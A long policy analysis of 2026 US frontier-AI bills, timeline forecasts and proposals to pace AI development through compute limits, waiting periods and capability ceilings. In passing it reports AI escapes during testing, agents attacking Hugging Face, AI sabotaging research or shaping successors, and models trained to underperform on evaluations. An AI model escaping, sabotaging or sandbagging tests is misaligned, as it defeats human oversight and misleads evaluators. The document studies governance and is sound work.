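Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, has been the main obstacle to agreement in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years in a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

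Their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank that supported the bill, says the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states in charge of how people use AI. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and also preempt state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws.

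Overriding the existing state laws would barely change the pace of frontier progress, because SB 53 and RAISE require paperwork that costs a leading developer very little. Preemption would matter more if a state later tried to pass something like SB 1047, which would have set conditions on training and internal use. A three-year ban from mid-2026 would have blocked such a law until mid-2029. Preemption could therefore remove some of the strongest potential limits on development without visibly changing how fast companies were working at the time.

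### The three bills

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The sponsors' summary lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Most of this resembles SB 53. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill also went further than any state law by letting a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment.

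The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

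*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
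| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of inputs to development |

MONITOR's licence would apply at release, so it would directly affect only the public frontier unless another part of the law also restricted internal use.

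The SAFE draft would affect the internal frontier much more. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as external release, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit inputs to development such as computing power. It could require human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No current law gives a US official comparable control over training. But the draft would only allow CAISI to set such limits, not require it to, and progress would not slow if CAISI never set them or set them too high.

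The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could slow research indirectly by making companies more cautious about letting agents run experiments, since the escapes of 2026 all happened during testing.

### Prospects after the elections

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

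The November elections somewhat improve the three proposals' odds. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats retake Congress in January, and nearly all the proposals' sponsors are Democrats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means some Republican support, and SAFE has only one Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, but Trahan's revised version, which also dropped preemption, has none. The two changes may be related. Trahan says talks with Obernolte are continuing.

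A bill that passes both chambers still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which has unusually broad support. Trump therefore seems likely to veto SAFE, and Congress seems unlikely to override him.

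However, Trump's position is less fixed than it may appear. His administration fought state AI laws but also stopped the distribution of Fable 5, and Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump might accept formal licensing of releases, which officials already practise informally, while rejecting limits on training. Another serious incident could also quickly change opinion in both parties, as Mythos did.

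### Whether forecasts moved with policy

If experts thought these policy changes had much effect on the pace of AI, their forecasts should have changed in response. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published three updates in 2026 that allow a rough check. Two of its milestones are the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, the equivalent for the best human AI researchers.

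| Update | Recent policy | Change in forecast | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Order against state laws; SB 53 takes effect | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New models and a faster trend in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Voluntary federal reviews; hold on Anthropic's models | Slightly earlier | Better methods and more evidence |
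| November 2026 | White House Accord | Superhuman AI Researcher now likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also cites how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, which led Kokotajlo to cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly moved, even though the government had intervened in two frontier releases that summer. The forecasts shortened after federal policy loosened and again after it tightened, which suggests that policy had little influence on them.

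The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

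The group estimated the 2027 date in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's judgment about research directions gives the end of 2027 at the latest. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods share a good deal of evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the date than it seems.

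The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This makes it closer to an estimate of progress without a strong law, so it can't be evidence that a law strong enough to cause such a slowdown would fail. Lifland and colleagues clearly think people could slow the technology, because they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

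Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Sentinel, a forecasting group, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects more reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics. All of these dates could be wrong, but METR's findings, rather than any change in American law, prompted the reassessments.

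Forecasters may have allowed for weak regulation from the start. If so, a weak law would not change their forecasts, and a repeal might not either.

### Does uncertainty do more harm than rules?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, argue that uncertainty about what the rules will be harms innovation more than the rules themselves. They think the evidence on regulation is mixed, partly because it is hard to separate the effects of a law like the GDPR from those of other changes, but that the evidence on uncertainty is more consistent. They say Trump's order against state laws could itself discourage innovation, because companies can't tell which laws will survive in court.

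Uncertainty about future rules can delay a large investment that a company can't undo. Suppose a $10 billion data centre would be worth $13 billion if no strict law passes and $8 billion if one does, and each outcome is equally likely. Building now has an expected gain of $0.5 billion. If the company waits a year to see whether the law passes, it can skip the project if it does, which leaves an even chance of gaining $3 billion. That is worth about $1.4 billion today at a 10% discount rate, so the company waits. If the rules were certain and the data centre would be worth $10.5 billion under them, the company would build immediately for the same $0.5 billion gain.

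Their best evidence comes from medical devices. The first company with a new kind of device spends about a third longer in the US approval process than companies that follow it, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish clear guidance. A first device also raises real safety questions that later ones don't, so unclear rules may explain only part of the delay, but the effect of guidance suggests they explain some of it. They also cite research linking uncertainty to lower research spending, less risk-taking and fewer patents. Some of that research is about monetary policy, which is very different from AI law.

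Most of these studies show that uncertainty is harmful but don't compare its effect with that of a specific rule. Uncertainty could consistently do a small amount of damage and still do less than an occasional rule with a large effect, such as a cap on training compute. A clear and permanent ban on large training runs would leave no uncertainty, yet it would slow progress far more than confusion about state paperwork.

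Frontier developers also have less reason to wait than most companies. In the data centre example, if a year's delay let rivals take two thirds of the potential gain, waiting would be worth only about $0.45 billion, slightly less than building at once. AI investment kept growing through 2026 despite disputes over state laws, a surprise export control and rapidly changing bills in Congress. It might have grown faster with settled rules, but uncertainty didn't stop it. The argument that uncertainty delays investment probably applies better to small firms, which can't move projects or keep large legal teams.

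### A rough sum for the expected delay

Because a strong federal law may never pass, its effect on timelines should be weighted by its chance of passing. A law also can't slow anything until its rules start to apply. For a law that slows progress by a share s, the expected delay at a chosen date is roughly

expected delay = chance of law × s × (months until that date − months until the law passes − start-up months)

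with the bracket counted as zero if it is negative.

Every input below is an assumption, except the start-up time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress passes a law like SAFE in December 2027, a 25% chance that the president then signs it, and a 10% chance that Congress overrides a veto. The chance of a law is

0.30 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 10%

If SAFE passed in December 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in June 2029. If they then slowed progress by 30%, the frontier would be nine months behind by December 2031. Multiplying by the 10% chance of a law gives an expected delay of about 27 days.

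| Change to the assumptions | Delay if the law passes | Expected delay by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 0.9 months |
| 30% chance of a law | 9 months | 2.7 months |
| Start-up time of 6 months | 12.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 3% slowdown | 0.9 months | 0.1 months |

The average is a little misleading because the most likely outcome is no delay, and the alternative is a long delay. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 30% slowdown, which is a guess about how a regulator would use its powers.

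The start-up time matters most if the short forecasts are right. Even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until July 2028, after the year when the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers. For any forecast date before July 2028, this formula gives an expected delay of zero.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models is the exception, since it would start almost immediately. If a law granting this power had a 10% chance of passing, and officials then had a one-in-three chance of using it to stop frontier development for three months, the expected delay would grow by about three days. An actual order would stop work for the full three months, and it could come before AI had taken over most of the research.

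## Models of rules strong enough to slow development

None of the American, European or Chinese laws on frontier models limits how fast a company may improve a model it keeps in-house. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to make such limits possible, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They called the aim "pacing", or deliberately controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed concrete rules, which the group called tentative.

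### The main designs

Most of the designs in the table come from that essay. The waiting period comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

| Design | What a developer must do | Who checks | How it might evade the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on frontier training | Use all its computing power to serve customers | Auditors who can see how it uses its chips | Stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum compute shares | Give customers at least 70% of compute and published safety research at least 25% | Outside auditors inside the company, whistleblowers | Have a customer produce training data and send it back |
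| Old models only | Do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors who review what its models do | Disguise research as other work |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | An auditor who records when the model was ready | Improve models in steps too small to count as new |
| Capability ceiling | Do AI research only with models below a fixed score | Government or outside testers | Train models to underperform on the tests |
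| Risk limit | Keep estimated risk below a set level | Several outside assessors | Hide evidence or put pressure on the assessors |

A ban on training is the easiest rule to write, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. It would not stop all progress, because people could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

The compute shares would leave 5% for capability research. The illustrative company in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. Companies would have to publish the work they do with the 25% for safety, because most research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. However, a company might avoid testing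 its production systems if it had to publish the code. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some secrets, and raise the share once the arrangement seemed to work.

Besides slowing research, the rule on old models would often let customers use a model before the company's own researchers could, which would give society more time to react. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. The rule has little effect unless AI is speeding up research, so people who doubt that AI will do so give up little by accepting it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think that limits on compute are about as good or slightly better, because they slow work immediately, and that combining the two would be best.

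A waiting period needs a clear starting date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. Until the wait ended, the developer could keep training the model but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the public gets the model. Rules on release would then also slow research. For example, a 30-day government review would add 30 days to the wait.

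All these limits on inputs depend on knowing what a company does with its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule that never mentions compute fails if a developer can do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, classify it, publish the totals and let an auditor verify them. In the web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%.

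Risk limits are the most flexible design and the hardest to administer. Assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of a company's plans, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each stay below a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, their combined risk could reach about 42%, compared with an assumed 75% at full speed. If the rule stretched the same stage of development to 30 months, the combined risk could reach 60%. A monthly limit would need to fall over time or come with a limit on the total.

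The AI Futures Project's essay called risk limits the ideal if governments could run them well. By November, its blog had published a strong objection, Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Assessors might also intervene too late or hold up development for too long. Westover would start with blunter rules, such as a six-month minimum age for models used in AI research. Counting months or chips is less precise than measuring risk, but companies would find the result harder to dispute.

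### A ceiling measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of ceiling, under which companies would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

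A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is another form of log-perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has published for its own models:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability ceiling would be a minimum perplexity.

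Companies could probably get around a limit on perplexity fairly easily. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way. Companies also divide text into fragments differently, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, particularly for pretraining.

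### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

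In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use if the risk is unacceptable. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

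Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

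These steps are voluntary, and outsiders can't easily tell how much they slow development. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Audited records of compute use could settle the question.

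### Why a wait compounds

A waiting period doesn't stop research. Researchers carry on with the previous model, which helps them less, until they may use the new one. As long as building a generation takes longer than the wait, the time added to each generation is

added time = wait × (1 − speed with old model / speed with new model)

If each new model makes research a third faster than the one before, a two-month wait adds 2 × (1 − 3/4), or half a month, to every generation. The table assumes that a developer finishes generation 1 in month 0, when the rules start, that generation 2 would take six months without them, and that earlier generations followed the same pattern.

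| Generation | No rule | Two-month wait | Models at least nine months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 6.0 | Month 6.5 (0.5 behind) | Month 8.3 (2.3 behind) |
| 3 | Month 10.5 | Month 11.5 (1.0 behind) | Month 14.4 (3.9 behind) |
| 4 | Month 13.9 | Month 15.4 (1.5 behind) | Month 19.6 (5.8 behind) |
| 5 | Month 16.4 | Month 18.4 (2.0 behind) | Month 24.0 (7.6 behind) |
| 6 | Month 18.3 | Month 20.8 (2.5 behind) | Month 27.3 (9.0 behind) |
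| 7 | Month 19.7 | Month 22.7 (3.0 behind) | Month 30.2 (10.5 behind) |

By the sixth generation, a two-month wait has put the developer more than two months behind. Each model arrives late, so researchers also start using it late to build the next one, and the developer never recovers the lost time. The slowdown also grows as research speeds up. An extra half month makes the second generation take 8% longer, but it makes the sixth take 26% longer because the sixth would otherwise have taken less than two months. The developer then builds the seventh in less time than the wait, so its researchers can't use the sixth to build it.

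This makes a waiting period different from the release delays discussed earlier, which stay fixed if research continues with the new model. The effect of a waiting period depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model made researchers only 5% faster, a two-month wait would add about three days to each generation.

### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of how AI speeds up AI research. The simulations use two milestones: the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays:

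| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone moves more than the first because the lag has more time to accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest takeoff model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They think the effect is fairly small because the older model researchers use while they wait is only slightly behind the new one.

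In the same simulations, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably much shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting in the meantime and use what they learn when the run starts. The estimate is consistent with Amodei's description of the delay as substantial, since Anthropic could lose its lead over a rival in six weeks even if the date of dangerous capabilities changed by no more than a few days.

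Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that started later or covered only major models would have less effect. He also assumes that AI will greatly speed up research. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a rule that began in January would have only months to slow development before then. If that milestone were several years away, the same wait would apply to more generations of models, though each model might also add less to the speed of research.

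Lifland says the delays are medians of wide distributions but does not give a range in months. Such forecasts can be sensitive to a single assumption. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will matter in real use. That change moved the white-collar milestone from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is four to six times the delay that Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay may be less uncertain than the milestone date, because each simulation compares progress with and without the rule under the same assumptions.

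Limits on compute appear to slow development more than waiting periods do. Larsen and Dean estimate that allowing only 15% of compute for capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, but the delay is about three times what Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. This suggests that a serious slowdown would require taking resources away from research, not just keeping the newest model out of it for a few weeks.

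### Two economic models

Economists have begun to study why companies would not slow down by themselves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much compute to devote to capability research. A company gains by arriving first, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three hope to win. Each therefore bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Progress in the model follows

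speed = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever share goes to research. At full speed, companies put 50% into research and take 18 months. If a company uses a share x instead, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

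| Share of compute for capability research | Time between the two milestones |
|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 15% | 25.4 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months |
| About 0.06% | 69 months |

Gan reports the 22-month result for 25%. Halving the research share adds only about four months because speed depends on the square root of that share and because a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. The 10% row is close to the 70% and 25% minimums, which leave 5% for capability research, because the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capability as much as another 5%.

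Gan also calculates that a pace of 69 months would best serve the three companies if a common rule bound them all. At that pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. By the formula, it corresponds to a research share of about 0.06%, which is nearly a ban. Most of the gap between racing and coordination comes from the contest to be first. When one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed.

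These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the model doesn't independently support either. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend 50% on research, and adjusts how much an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning until the model produces that share. That adjustment fails if the period between the milestones is shorter than about 13 months, which is quite possible under the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts. The more general conclusion, that a company bears only part of the risk it creates, depends much less on the exact numbers.

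A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines where extra compute for safety research should come from. Gan finds that taking it from customers, and taking more of it early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. That is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. However, the regulator in this model can delay each level of capability only by a limited amount and take only a limited amount of service from customers, which rules out anything like the 69-month pace. The result shows that safety rules need not slow the frontier, but a 51% risk is still extremely high.

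### Too weak or harmful

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the policy delays that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because research would continue with older models. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's legislative proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low.

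The AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but wants much more. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is too short for the US to slow down alone for that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year gained from their compute limit would probably not be enough, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

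Other critics think slowing down could be dangerous. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing but says nobody has agreed on what it means in practice, so governments might adopt a badly designed version in a crisis. The AI Daily Brief lists further complaints about the employees' letter, including naivety about China and the suspicion that large companies want rules that protect them.

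Competition with China limits how far the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. It could use that compute to run more AI researchers and experiments, and so speed up again if necessary. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on officials noticing in time that the lead was disappearing.

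A pause could also lose some of its effect when it ended. If computing power grew fourfold during a year without training, companies might quickly recover part of the lost time once they restarted. The AI Futures Project is particularly concerned about this happening after long international agreements, during which a large stock of unused compute could accumulate.

### Cost-benefit review and the courts

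A US agency would normally have to show that the benefits of one of these rules justify its costs. For major regulations, executive departments must estimate both in dollars, and a White House office reviews the estimates. The agency must then invite public comments and respond to the important ones.

The cost-benefit estimate for a rule that slows AI would depend almost entirely on how much the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose a few months' delay costs the economy $100 billion in lost benefits. If the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $50 trillion, the rule breaks even by reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would instead kill everyone in the United States, and the agency values each life at roughly $13 million, as American regulators often do, the required reduction is only about 0.002 points. The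 required reduction is almost a hundred times larger in the first case than in the second, and no current method could show reliably whether the rule achieved either.

Companies could then challenge the rule in court. Judges can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored an important cost or gave poor reasons for its decision. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear authority from Congress for regulations of major economic and political significance. A limit on frontier training would very likely have that significance, so an agency that based one on an old law written for another purpose would take a considerable legal risk.

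Putting such rules in place is also slow. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that AI rules would take four to six years to go from the start of the legislative process to an enforceable regulation, including 12 to 24 months for public comments and revisions. That would be 2030 at the earliest, by which time many forecasters expect AI to have surpassed human researchers. The estimate is informal and may be too pessimistic, because Congress could write a simple limit directly into law. A 60-day waiting period or a 15% cap on research compute would suit this approach much better than a risk limit, which would first require officials to choose assessors and methods.

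The government can move faster under national security powers. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, although some designs might need Congress. Export control decisions are largely exempt from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within three days of its release. But export control law covers the transfer of technology to foreigners, so it would be a poor basis for limiting how much compute an American company's American staff may use for research.
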